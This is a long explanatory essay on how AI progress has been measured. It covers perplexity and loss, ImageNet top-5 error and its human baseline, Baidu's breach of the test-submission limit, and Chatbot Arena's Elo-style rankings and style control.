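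Perplexity has problems besides averaging. Veličković and colleagues also looked at single yes-or-no predictions. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident, and another is right 85% of the time and always 99% confident. The first has a perplexity of 1.65 and the second 2.01. Lower is better, so the model that makes more mistakes ranks higher. That ranking can be defended, because a forecaster who is 99% sure and wrong about one time in seven has a serious fault, and perplexity exposes it. But perplexity combines accuracy and how well confidence matches accuracy into one number, so a user who only wants right answers may pick the wrong model.

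Whether a lower loss means higher accuracy seems to depend on how familiar the test is. Veličković and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths it had trained on, up to 16 digits, accuracy rose as loss fell, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 digits, copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. This is a toy problem on which Transformers are known to do poorly, but people who cite loss as evidence of intelligence usually have unfamiliar problems in mind.

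Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, tested which words in a sentence account for a model's perplexity. They gave four small open models pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". If a model knows the grammar, the wrong word should account for the difference in perplexity. The models usually gave the correct sentence lower perplexity, but in the grammar tasks the crucial words explained at most half of the difference, and some of the rest came from the full stop. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues other than the expected ones. They may be right, but a human reader who stumbles over "himself" might well read the next few words with more suspicion too.

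Other studies have compared loss with scores on practical tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published results and found that task performance improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern. Jacob Springer and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can even make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower on several benchmarks than an earlier version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

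Comparing models with people shows even more clearly that low loss is not the same as intelligence. In 1992, Brown and colleagues thought that people probably predicted English better than their model did. Thirty years later, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to guess the next token of web text and found that they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. If loss measured intelligence, machines would have surpassed people by 2020, even though the models that did so could not reliably add two long numbers.

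### Within one recipe

Defenders of loss also make a narrower claim, which holds up much better. A company that changes only the scale of its models, and keeps the data, tokenization and type of network fixed, can rely on loss to judge which model is better. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same text and found that models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, all the models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. Loss ranked the models correctly, but nobody could have predicted that threshold from the loss curve. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld had found a similar limit in 1998, when perplexity worked better for models of one family than for a mixture of families.

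Unlike task scores, loss also changes smoothly, so a small experiment can show that one method is slightly better than another long before either produces a model that can pass an examination.

Perplexity is less reliable for comparing models built with different recipes, first because they may split text into different tokens. Suppose two models predict an article equally well, each needing 4,000 bits to encode it, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. The first has a perplexity of 8.4 per token and the second 5.7, only because they split the article differently. Counting bits per character removes this problem, as Brown and colleagues had seen. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues used this measure in 2024 on about thirty public models from different makers, and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as the number of bits fell. This is the best evidence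 that loss is informative across recipes. The comparison required text that matched the abilities under test, such as computer code for programming, and that was recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen it.

Most of those models had only learnt to predict text. Chatbots are trained further, with rewards for helpful or correct answers, and this usually makes them worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Much of the progress in mathematics and programming since late 2024 has come from this further training, which the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 do not cover. Companies seldom publish the loss of their leading models, and outsiders could not compare the figures anyway, because each company measures loss on its own private text. Lawmakers who wanted a number for a model's power used the amount of compute instead of the loss.

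## ImageNet and top-5 error

Most AI researchers accepted the neural networks behind the scaling laws after a 2012 contest in naming what photographs show. The contest drew on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, and ranked entries by *top-5 error*, the share of photographs whose official label is not among a program's five best guesses. In early 2015 Microsoft and Google reported error rates lower than the human rate, which came from one graduate student. Many people took these results as news about machine vision in general.

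### A thousand nouns

ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, with whippet under dog and dog under animal. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea for ImageNet to a conversation at Princeton. The linguist Christiane Fellbaum told Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor, about an abandoned plan to find one picture for every concept in WordNet. Li wanted hundreds for each. Senior colleagues thought the project too ambitious for someone at her stage, and funders turned her down.

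Li's team searched for each concept on image search engines, in English and several other languages. Only about one result in ten showed the concept, so people had to check every image. Li's collaborator Jia Deng calculated that this would take undergraduates 19 years. The team instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people by the piece for small tasks, and about 49,000 workers in 167 countries did the checking.

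*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own history of the contest, describes the labelling task. Each worker saw a definition and a set of candidate pictures, and marked those that contained the thing defined. At least ten workers voted on a first sample from each category. An algorithm then calculated how much agreement the remaining pictures needed, which might be five votes for a Burmese cat and fewer for a cat of any kind. When a separate group checked pictures from 80 categories of mammals and vehicles, 99.7% were correctly labelled.

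Yes-or-no questions made the work cheap, but workers never chose between labels. A worker who accepted a photograph as a Norfolk terrier might also have accepted it as a Norwich terrier if the search engine had returned it for that breed. The search results therefore largely determined the labels for categories that most people cannot tell apart.

Denton and colleagues object to the underlying assumption that everybody sees the same thing in a picture, so that any worker can stand in for any other. ImageNet's creators did not publish what the workers earned or which countries most of them lived in. The pictures also reflect the habits of people who post photos online. Trout tend to appear as fishing trophies and lobsters as meals, so a program can learn to label a trout correctly by recognising the angler holding it.

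The sharpest dispute concerned the categories for people, which came from WordNet and included insults and moral judgements such as "bad person". ImageNet's creators removed about half of the pictures of people in 2019, after a critical art project drew attention to them. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reviews what has changed since. The removals hardly affected the contest, because only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, groom and baseball player).

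The organisers picked most of the contest's categories by lot. In 2010 they drew concepts at random from ImageNet and threw out the ones that seemed too obscure. No category could contain another, so "dog" could not appear alongside "whippet". In 2011 they replaced 321 categories, including "New Zealand beach", because a new part of the contest asked programs to draw a box around the object. In 2012 they swapped 90 more for breeds of dog, to test fine distinctions, and the list has stayed the same since. It has 120 breeds of dog. It also has velvet, the space bar, and both "sunglass" and "sunglasses". (In WordNet a sunglass is a lens for starting fires. Search engines do not seem to have known this.)

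### One label, five guesses

An older contest, PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories, and a small group of people could label its pictures carefully. ImageNet's contest had 1,000 categories and, from 2011, 150,000 test photographs. Checking every photograph for every category would have required 150 million judgements, so the organisers recorded only one label per photograph.

That creates a problem when a photograph shows a strawberry and an apple and its label is "strawberry". A program has no way to know which fruit the organisers had in mind. They therefore let each program name five categories and counted the answer as correct if any of the five matched. In symbols,

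error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

where N is the number of photographs, Cᵢ is the label of photograph i, and cᵢⱼ is the program's j-th guess for it, with j running from 1 to 5. The cost d is 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 if it does not. Taking the minimum means that only the best of the five guesses counts.

Suppose a program's five guesses for the photograph of the strawberry and the apple are, in order of confidence, "Granny Smith", "strawberry", "fig", "pomegranate" and "mixing bowl". Its top-5 error here is 0. Its *top-1 error*, which counts only the first guess, is 1, even though the photograph does contain a Granny Smith.

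Five guesses also help a program that is merely unsure. Shown one terrier on a plain lawn, it can list five breeds of terrier and be marked correct if any of them matches the label. The organisers meant the rule to avoid penalising programs for a gap in the labels, but it also allows hedging, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The network that won in 2012 had a top-5 error of about 15%, but its first guess was wrong 37% of the time.

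For the first two years the organisers also calculated a *hierarchical error*, because they reasoned that mistaking one breed of dog for another is less serious than mistaking a dog for a container ship. The penalty for a wrong guess was the height, in the WordNet tree, of the lowest concept that covers both the guess and the label. In a simplified tree where "terrier" is directly above the terrier breeds, the penalty for confusing two of them is 1. If the lowest concept that covers both a terrier and a ship is "object", eight levels above the breeds, the penalty for confusing them is 8.

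Russakovsky and colleagues explain that all three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error, the simplest. This was reasonable, but there was little evidence for it. The two earlier contests had 15 entries between them, most of them several points apart, and almost any sensible measure would have ranked them the same way. In 2014 the third- and fourth-placed entries scored 8.06% and 8.11%, and nobody had shown that the measures would agree when scores were that close. The organisers had also dropped the hierarchical score, the only one of the three that reflected how bad a mistake was.

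### Toronto, 2012

The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto scored 15.3%, and the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, scored 26.2%. The Toronto team's winning entry was trained on extra ImageNet pictures. With only the contest's training pictures, the team scored 16.4%, which is the fairer comparison and still a lead of almost ten percentage points.

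Earlier entrants had designed by hand the features their programs detected, such as the directions of edges, and had trained only the last step, which turned features into a label. The Toronto team trained a *convolutional neural network*, a design from the 1980s that detects the same small patterns anywhere in a picture and learns from examples which patterns to detect. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, far too many to set with the few thousand pictures in older collections. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million pictures, and the team trained the network on them in about a week using two graphics cards made for video games.

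Researchers quickly adopted convolutional networks. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used them. In 2014 nearly all did. The winning top-5 error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. Companies invested about as quickly. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton formed a company, which Google bought within months for $44 million in an auction against Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, who had built convolutional networks in the 1980s, to run a new laboratory. Researchers in other fields wanted their own versions of ImageNet, and assembled MusicNet for recordings and ShapeNet for three-dimensional models.

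The choice of five guesses had little to do with this, because a gap of ten points would have shown up under any of the three measures. The shared test mattered more, because the losing methods were run by the people who knew them best, so nobody could suspect the Toronto team of beating a badly tuned rival. The common task framework had settled the same kind of argument in speech recognition. Neural networks had already improved speech recognition by then, as Denton and colleagues note, without persuading the rest of the field. But the contest also favored neural networks unusually strongly, because it offered far more training pictures than any earlier one, and networks gain more from extra examples than hand-designed features do. Neural networks might have lost a contest that gave each team ten pictures per category.

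### The reference human

Google's entry, GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.7% in 2014. Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford doctoral student who shared an office with the organisers, then wondered how a person would do. He describes how he found out in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014).

Andrej Karpathy built a web page that showed one photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and asked for five choices. He considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers, then paying undergraduates, and then held a labelling party for the experts in his own laboratory. They found the task too hard because they forgot which categories existed. Even when he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories, his colleagues got 13% to 15% of the photographs wrong. He then practised on 500 photographs and labelled 1,500 from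 the test set himself, at about one a minute. His top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs.

A second volunteer practised on 100 photographs, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues, who report both volunteers' results, attribute almost half of the second volunteer's mistakes to not noticing that the right category was on the list. In those cases the volunteer could presumably see the object but failed to remember that its name was an option.

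Karpathy made 76 mistakes, 28 of which were confusions between similar animals, mostly breeds of dog and species of bird or monkey. GoogLeNet made 102, only seven of them of this kind. Without these mistakes, Karpathy's error rate would have been 3.2% and GoogLeNet's 6.3%, and the gap between them would have been almost twice as large. The date on which computers overtook a person therefore depended partly on the organisers' decision, two years earlier, to add 90 more dog breeds.

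GoogLeNet and Karpathy had quite different abilities, though their scores were within two points of each other. The rest of the network's mistakes were unlike his. In 22 photographs, it missed very small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in a hand. Karpathy missed none for that reason, since a person can guess at a quill from a few feathers near some fingers. Thirteen of the network's failures involved photographs with colour filters, and six involved drawings, toys, statues or shadows.

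### Better than human

On 6 February 2015 a Microsoft team led by Kaiming He reported an error of 4.94% and described it as the first to surpass "human-level performance". Five days later Google reported 4.8% and compared it with "human raters", in the plural. A web page of Karpathy's own credits the 5.1% to "our best annotators". By June AIwire (2015) was telling readers, "Humans have a 5.1 percent error rate on ImageNet tests". One student's week of labelling had become a fact about the species in nine months. (Karpathy reports on his website that people jokingly call him the reference human for ImageNet.)

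Microsoft's lead over Karpathy was 0.16 points. His error rate was measured on 1,500 photographs and has a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 points, so he might easily have scored 4.5% or 5.7% on a different 1,500. The lead was too small to establish which was better, but the result showed that a network could roughly match a practised person at this task, which would have been surprising in 2011.

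"Human accuracy is not a point," Karpathy wrote in a note he added to his post that month. "It lives on a tradeoff curve." People make fewer mistakes with more practice and patience, and his own error rate was one point on that curve. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might reach an error rate of 3%. On the 204 photographs that both volunteers labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. The year in which machines overtook people depends on which of these figures is taken as human accuracy.

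| Who stands for people | Top-5 error | First winning or record result below it |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's colleagues, little practice | 13–15% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Second volunteer, 100 practice photographs | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Karpathy, 500 practice photographs | 5.1% | February 2015 (4.94%) |
| A group of dedicated experts (Karpathy's guess) | about 3% | 2016 (2.99%) |
| Either of the two volunteers right | 2.4% | 2017 (2.25%) |

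The Microsoft paper also cautioned that a better result on this collection did not mean that machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that the network still made obvious mistakes on things people find trivial. Few retellings included this caveat. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, was more careful than most. It cited the fall in error from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015 as a sign of rapid progress, and gave the human figure as 5% "according to one error measure". A reader would still have thought that somebody had measured people in general. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* makes more thoughtful use of the same experiment. The group studies how long machines take to get from the level of a poor human performer to that of a good one, but its human range for this task also comes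 from the contest's two volunteers.

### Baidu's thirty accounts

The ImageNet organisers (2015) announced in May of that year that someone had broken the rules. They wrote that new results "often attract significant attention" from industry and the press as well as from researchers.

The organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test photographs on their own server. A team could upload its program's answers and learn its score, but only twice a week. According to a statement ImageNet issued in June, a team from the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit allowed about 48 submissions. The team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March. During those months it reported error rates of 5.98% and then 4.58%, the lowest anyone had announced.

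Matthew Zeiler, whose company Clarifai had won in 2013, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was exactly why the contest had a hidden test set (repeated in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test*, 2015). As with the hourly tests in speech recognition, a team could test many near-identical versions and keep the one that scored best by luck. The organisers pointed out that a team could also use the scores to decide which idea to pursue next.

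The first kind of advantage is easy to estimate. If 200 equally good programs, each with a true error of 4.6%, made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would look about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points. Versions of a single program make mostly the same mistakes, so luck would have given Baidu much less than 0.18 points, and its network was probably about as good as its rivals. The second kind of advantage has no such limit, because hints from the test accumulate with each decision. Tenths of a point decided the races of 2015, so even a small advantage mattered.

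The organisers asked Baidu to stay out for 12 months, and the team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu then told its staff in a letter that an internal inquiry found that the team's leader, Ren Wu, had instructed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Stephen Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reported that the company had dismissed Wu. The engineers had not invented any results, but they had spent six months working around the limit, which suggests how much a tenth of a point mattered by then.

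### New photographs

Baidu broke the limit on test submissions, but the whole field had been reusing the same pictures for years. Most published results came from 50,000 *validation* photographs, whose labels anyone could download. Thousands of researchers had kept the ideas that did well on these photographs and dropped the rest. If that had fitted the programs to those particular photographs, some of the improvement might not carry over to new ones.

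Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar tested this in 2019 by recreating the test set. They collected new photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, from about the same period as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers checked the photographs in the same way as before, and the researchers chose ten for each of the 1,000 categories. They ran dozens of existing programs on both sets. Accuracy on the first guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most programs. The Toronto network of 2012 fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best program in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

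The programs' accuracy fell on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed, even though researchers had reused the old photographs for a decade. If researchers had been fitting their programs to the old photographs, the newest and most heavily tuned programs should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than the older ones.

Recht and colleagues suspected that their photographs were slightly harder than the originals. Each picture had an acceptance rate, the share of workers who agreed that it showed its category, and they had tried to match the original rates. When they instead picked the pictures with the highest rates, accuracy was about two points higher than on the original set. A program's score could therefore change by some 14 points depending on how the researchers chose among photographs from the same website that workers had checked in the same way. That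 is far more than the 1.7-point gap between Karpathy and GoogLeNet, which had seemed to reflect a difference between human and machine vision.

A year later Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that some pictures had reached a high acceptance rate by luck, because only a handful of workers had voted on each one, and that their true rate was lower. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the average drop of 11.7 points remained unexplained.

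### New labels

Other researchers kept the photographs and re-examined the labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues at Google collected every label that a set of good programs proposed for each validation photograph. For about half the photographs, the programs disagreed with one another or with the official label, so five people judged which proposals were acceptable. This process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. Beyer and colleagues left out the other 3,163 because no proposal was good enough.

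They then gave a program credit if its first guess was any of the acceptable labels, which solves the problem of the strawberry and the apple without allowing five guesses. Recent programs had improved much less by this standard than by their official scores. The best of them also agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Such a program can still raise its official score, but partly by learning which of two correct answers ImageNet uses as the label, or that a picture of sunglasses is labeled "sunglass".

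In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller published a method for finding plain labeling mistakes. It flags a picture when a trained program predicts a different label with high confidence. The method flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation photographs. Five Mechanical Turk workers compared each flagged photograph with examples of both categories and chose the official label, the program's label, both or neither. They confirmed a problem in 2,916 cases, or 5.8% of the validation set. This is a minimum, since nobody checked the unflagged photographs.

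The organisers had checked 1,500 test photographs by hand in 2014 and found five bad labels, or 0.3%. Northcutt and colleagues' figure of 5.8% is about twenty times higher, probably mostly because the two groups defined errors differently. Northcutt and colleagues included pictures that show both the labelled object and another one, which the organisers had treated as a separate problem. The best programs in 2015 had a total error rate below 5.8%, which was possible only because they had five guesses and had learnt from training pictures with the same quirks. Northcutt and colleagues also found that on the mislabelled photographs, smaller networks often matched the corrected labels better than larger ones, which were better at reproducing the mistakes.

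Shankar and colleagues (2020) also ran a more rigorous version of Karpathy's experiment. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, they spent a year comparing programs with five trained people. The five first went through about 40,000 photographs, from the original set and from Recht's, and recorded every correct label. Then they took the test themselves. Only the newest programs of 2020 matched the best of the five, so by this measure the claims of 2015 look about five years early. On the 590 categories of objects rather than living things, the people were still ahead of the best program by 4 points on the original photographs and 10 on Recht's.

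The five people did equally well on both sets, whereas every program did worse on Recht's. If the new photographs were simply harder, the people should have done worse too. The programs seem to have depended on something in the old photographs that people did not need. However, five trained labellers are a small sample, and the result applies to careful experts rather than ordinary people, who would do badly at telling terrier breeds apart.

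By 2022 the remaining errors were few enough for Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues at Google to review every mistake that some of the best programs still made on photographs with the fuller labels. In nearly half of these cases, the program had correctly named something the labellers had missed. Another 40% were plainly wrong to any human reviewer. By then the score understated the programs' accuracy by counting correct answers as mistakes, but it also made the programs look better than they were by not showing how odd some of their wrong answers were.

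### What came after top-5 error

The contest ended in 2017, when the winner's top-5 error was 2.25%. The test had reached *saturation*, meaning that the best systems scored too close to the limit to be distinguished. Researchers switched to top-1 accuracy on the same photographs and kept using it until scores passed 90%.

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the web, but not on ImageNet's labelled examples. Its first guess was right for 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs, the same share as a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples. When OpenAI tested both networks on sketches of the same categories, CLIP got 60% right and the standard network got 25%. After that it was hard to argue that an ImageNet score measured how well a program could see, and developers began to report results on dozens of image collections.

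Today's leading models answer questions about pictures and text together, and no single measure has the standing that top-5 error had. Several tests from 2026 use tasks that any sighted person can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Google with 544 questions in text and pictures. One question shows some mugs of coffee and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

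The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answers them repeatedly. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across the repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong at least once. Because the exam was designed to find weak spots, its results are little guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, though they do show that the weak spots are mostly in visual perception.

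*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar result with 24 models and 522 tasks that require an intuitive reading of a scene. Of 8,573 failed first attempts, 53% came from misperceiving what was visible, 41% from a wrong inference about something hidden, such as a person's intention, and only 5% from abstract reasoning. One failure in five was a misidentified object, person or role, although according to the 2015 headlines machines were better than people at naming objects. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause, so asking a second model would often not help.

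*HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short questions on tasks such as counting, reading text and following a moving object. It also finds that current models have consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy. It checks that people can do the tasks but explicitly declines to define human-level perception. This is a more modest and safer use of human performance than the 5.1% human error line, because the test requires only that people find the questions easy and does not depend on exactly how well any one person scored.

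When a model answers a question about a picture incorrectly, it is hard to tell whether it misread the picture or reasoned badly about it. *Lost in Perception* (2026) separates the two kinds of error for physics and geometry problems by giving models a checked description of the diagram. With the description, the models solved many of the problems they had failed, so they had misread those diagrams but were able to reason about them. Other problems stayed unsolved, which suggests the models reasoned badly about them. The experiment covered five models and none of the leading commercial ones, so the proportions of the two errors may well differ for the strongest systems.

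## Chatbot leaderboards and the Elo score

The organisers of the ImageNet contest could mark a guess right or wrong because every photograph had an official label, but most requests to chatbots, such as those for wedding toasts, holiday plans or help with broken code, have no official answer. In April 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score on the scale used for chess players. Within two years AI companies were citing their models' places on its *leaderboard*, a public ranking of systems by one score, when they announced new models.

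### Two answers and a vote

The researchers belonged to LMSYS, which had just released its own chatbot, Vicuna. They had tested Vicuna by having GPT-4 grade its answers, but this gave them no convenient way to rank a field that grew every week. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, called for a ranking that could handle many models without matching every pair, place a new model after a few trials, and put all the models in one order. Chess federations had needed the same things, and Elo's system provided them. Anthropic had also used Elo ratings in a paper on its own models.

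A visitor types any request and sees answers from two models, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing a winner, declaring a draw or rejecting both answers. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so that visitors don't favour a model because its name is famous.

In the first week, visitors cast 4,700 valid votes on nine models, all free to download. Vicuna, which LMSYS had made from Meta's LLaMA, came first with a rating of 1169. LLaMA came eighth with 932. LMSYS was ranking its own model, which could raise suspicion, but voters did not know which model was whose, and LMSYS published the votes so that anyone could recalculate the ratings.

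### Why Bradley–Terry replaced Elo

By the chess formula, a model with a 50-point lead should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) = 1 / 1.75 = 57%

with a tie counting as half a win. The lower-rated model still wins 43 votes in every 100.

Elo's method of calculating the ratings suited the Arena less well. It adjusts a player's rating after each event, which makes sense when players improve and when officials in different cities cannot consult a complete record of games. LMSYS had the complete record, and most of its models did not change. The method also gives recent results more weight, so the order of the votes matters, and the early ratings were unstable. LMSYS first dealt with this by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from that December, then announced a move to the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians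 published in 1952.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer then searches for the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes most probable. To get back to the familiar scale, LMSYS takes the logarithm of each strength, multiplies it by 400, and adds a constant:

score = 400 × log₁₀ π + constant

A model with 1.33 times the strength of another is therefore 50 points ahead and should win 57% of the votes, as before. The constant is as arbitrary as the midpoint of the chess scale. Scores were no longer updated step by step, but they still had four digits and could still be used to predict votes, and people went on calling them Elo scores.

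The Bradley–Terry model also kept the assumption that one number is enough to describe each competitor's strength. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 60 votes out of 100, and B to C in 60 out of 100, but split evenly between A and C. No set of ratings can reproduce all three results. The model's best fit puts A about 23 points above B and B about 23 above C, which predicts that A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 53% and A beats C 57%. Each prediction is off by about seven percentage points, but the leaderboard's scores don't show this error. In the Arena's first week, Zheng and colleagues found that predicted and actual win rates matched "relatively well". The assumption is therefore a fair approximation for a group of models that differ a lot in quality, but it matters more when the models are close.

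Even a clear gap between Elo scores can be hard to interpret. In its December update, LMSYS scored two versions of GPT-4 separately for the first time, giving 1201 to the version from March 2023 and 1152 to the one from June. Those scores imply that the older version would win about 57% of votes between the two. LMSYS offered three explanations: visitors might really have preferred the older version, the visitors and their requests might have changed over the summer, or the older version might have benefited from leaving the site before stronger rivals arrived. LMSYS put the March version back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

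### What counts as winning

The rules of chess determine who wins a game, whereas Arena results depend on the votes of people who choose to take part. In *Chatbot Arena*, the first full paper on the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people, and expected most of these people to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. The average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. The paper warned that these users' requests might not resemble professional use, and that the votes measured helpfulness but not safety.

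To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of the same pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. The students looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each pair. They agreed with the public on 73% to 83% of pairs, and with each other on 79% to 90%. Much of the disagreement was over requests where either answer was defensible, and most of the rest arose because public voters overlooked mistakes. On this sample, GPT-4 Turbo beat a small Meta model 81% of the time when the public voted and 87% to 89% when the students did. These win rates correspond to rating gaps of about 250 points and 330 to 370 points. Hasty voters seem to rank the models correctly but understate the gap between strong and weak ones.

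A separate experiment suggests that leaderboard voters overlook factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers and experts to judge answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

The size of a gap also depends on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a larger Meta model on 30 requests from each of several topics, using a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations, which correspond to rating leads of nearly 600 points and about 20. Thirty requests is a small sample, and the judge may favor answers from related models, but sampling error does not explain a difference that large. A single score averages over such topics, weighted by how often visitors ask about each.

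Those proportions change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, found that the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. It also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to visitors, so the scores of those models rest on requests from an earlier period. As with separate chess pools, only shared opponents connect a retired model to a new one, and the comparison is reliable only if the models faced similar requests. If Ann beats Bob at chess and Bob beats Carl at tennis, we can't infer from those results how Ann would do against Carl at either game.

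Finally, voters' standards change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes on fixed versions of models over many months and concludes that they have risen. This is almost invisible on the leaderboard, because the score measures which answer people preferred, not whether they were satisfied. A vote for "both are bad" counts as a tie, just like a vote for two excellent answers.

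### Length, lists and bold type

By the summer of 2024, two results puzzled regular users. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed this to voters liking long answers with plenty of formatting.

LMSYS estimated the effect by adding the appearance of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form, with length alone, the equation is

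log-odds that A beats B = βA − βB + γ × z

where the β terms are the models' strengths, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length of the two answers, and γ is the value that voters place on length. The division makes 40 words against 20 a big difference and 520 against 500 a small one. LMSYS then added similar terms for headings, bold type and lists, and called the result *style control*.

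Length mattered far more than formatting. Its normalised coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If one normalised unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival should win 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points.

When LMSYS controlled for style, meaning the length and formatting of answers, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2 mini, a small model from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Claude 3 Opus moved from 16th to 14th with a correction for length alone, to 8th with one for formatting alone, and to 10th with both. None of these is the model's true rank, because someone has to decide which features of an answer count as style, and the votes can't be used to decide that.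 A worked solution to a mathematics problem is often better than a bare number because it is longer, so correcting for length may remove some real quality. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised experiments to separate the effects of length and quality.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues later noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive, and in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* they extended the method to correct for emoji and positive tone as well.

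### Launches, headlines and bets

The Arena became popular for several reasons besides its accuracy. Visitors got free access to expensive models, and companies got thousands of judgements from real people at little cost. Visitors also wrote new requests every day, so models could not memorise the answers, as many people worried they could with fixed tests. The single ranked list was easy to quote.

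In spring 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o on the site under a joke name, and one of its researchers announced the score at the model's launch. That November, according to Singh and colleagues, an experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took it back on the 21st. On 4 March 2025 GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 reached the top on the same day. Smaller companies competed on specialised rankings. The French company Mistral, for example, launched a coding model that was in joint first place on Copilot Arena, an offshoot for programmers (Willison, 2025). By April 2025 the project, then called LMArena, had evaluated more than 400 models and run more than 300 pre-release evaluations (LMArena, 2025).

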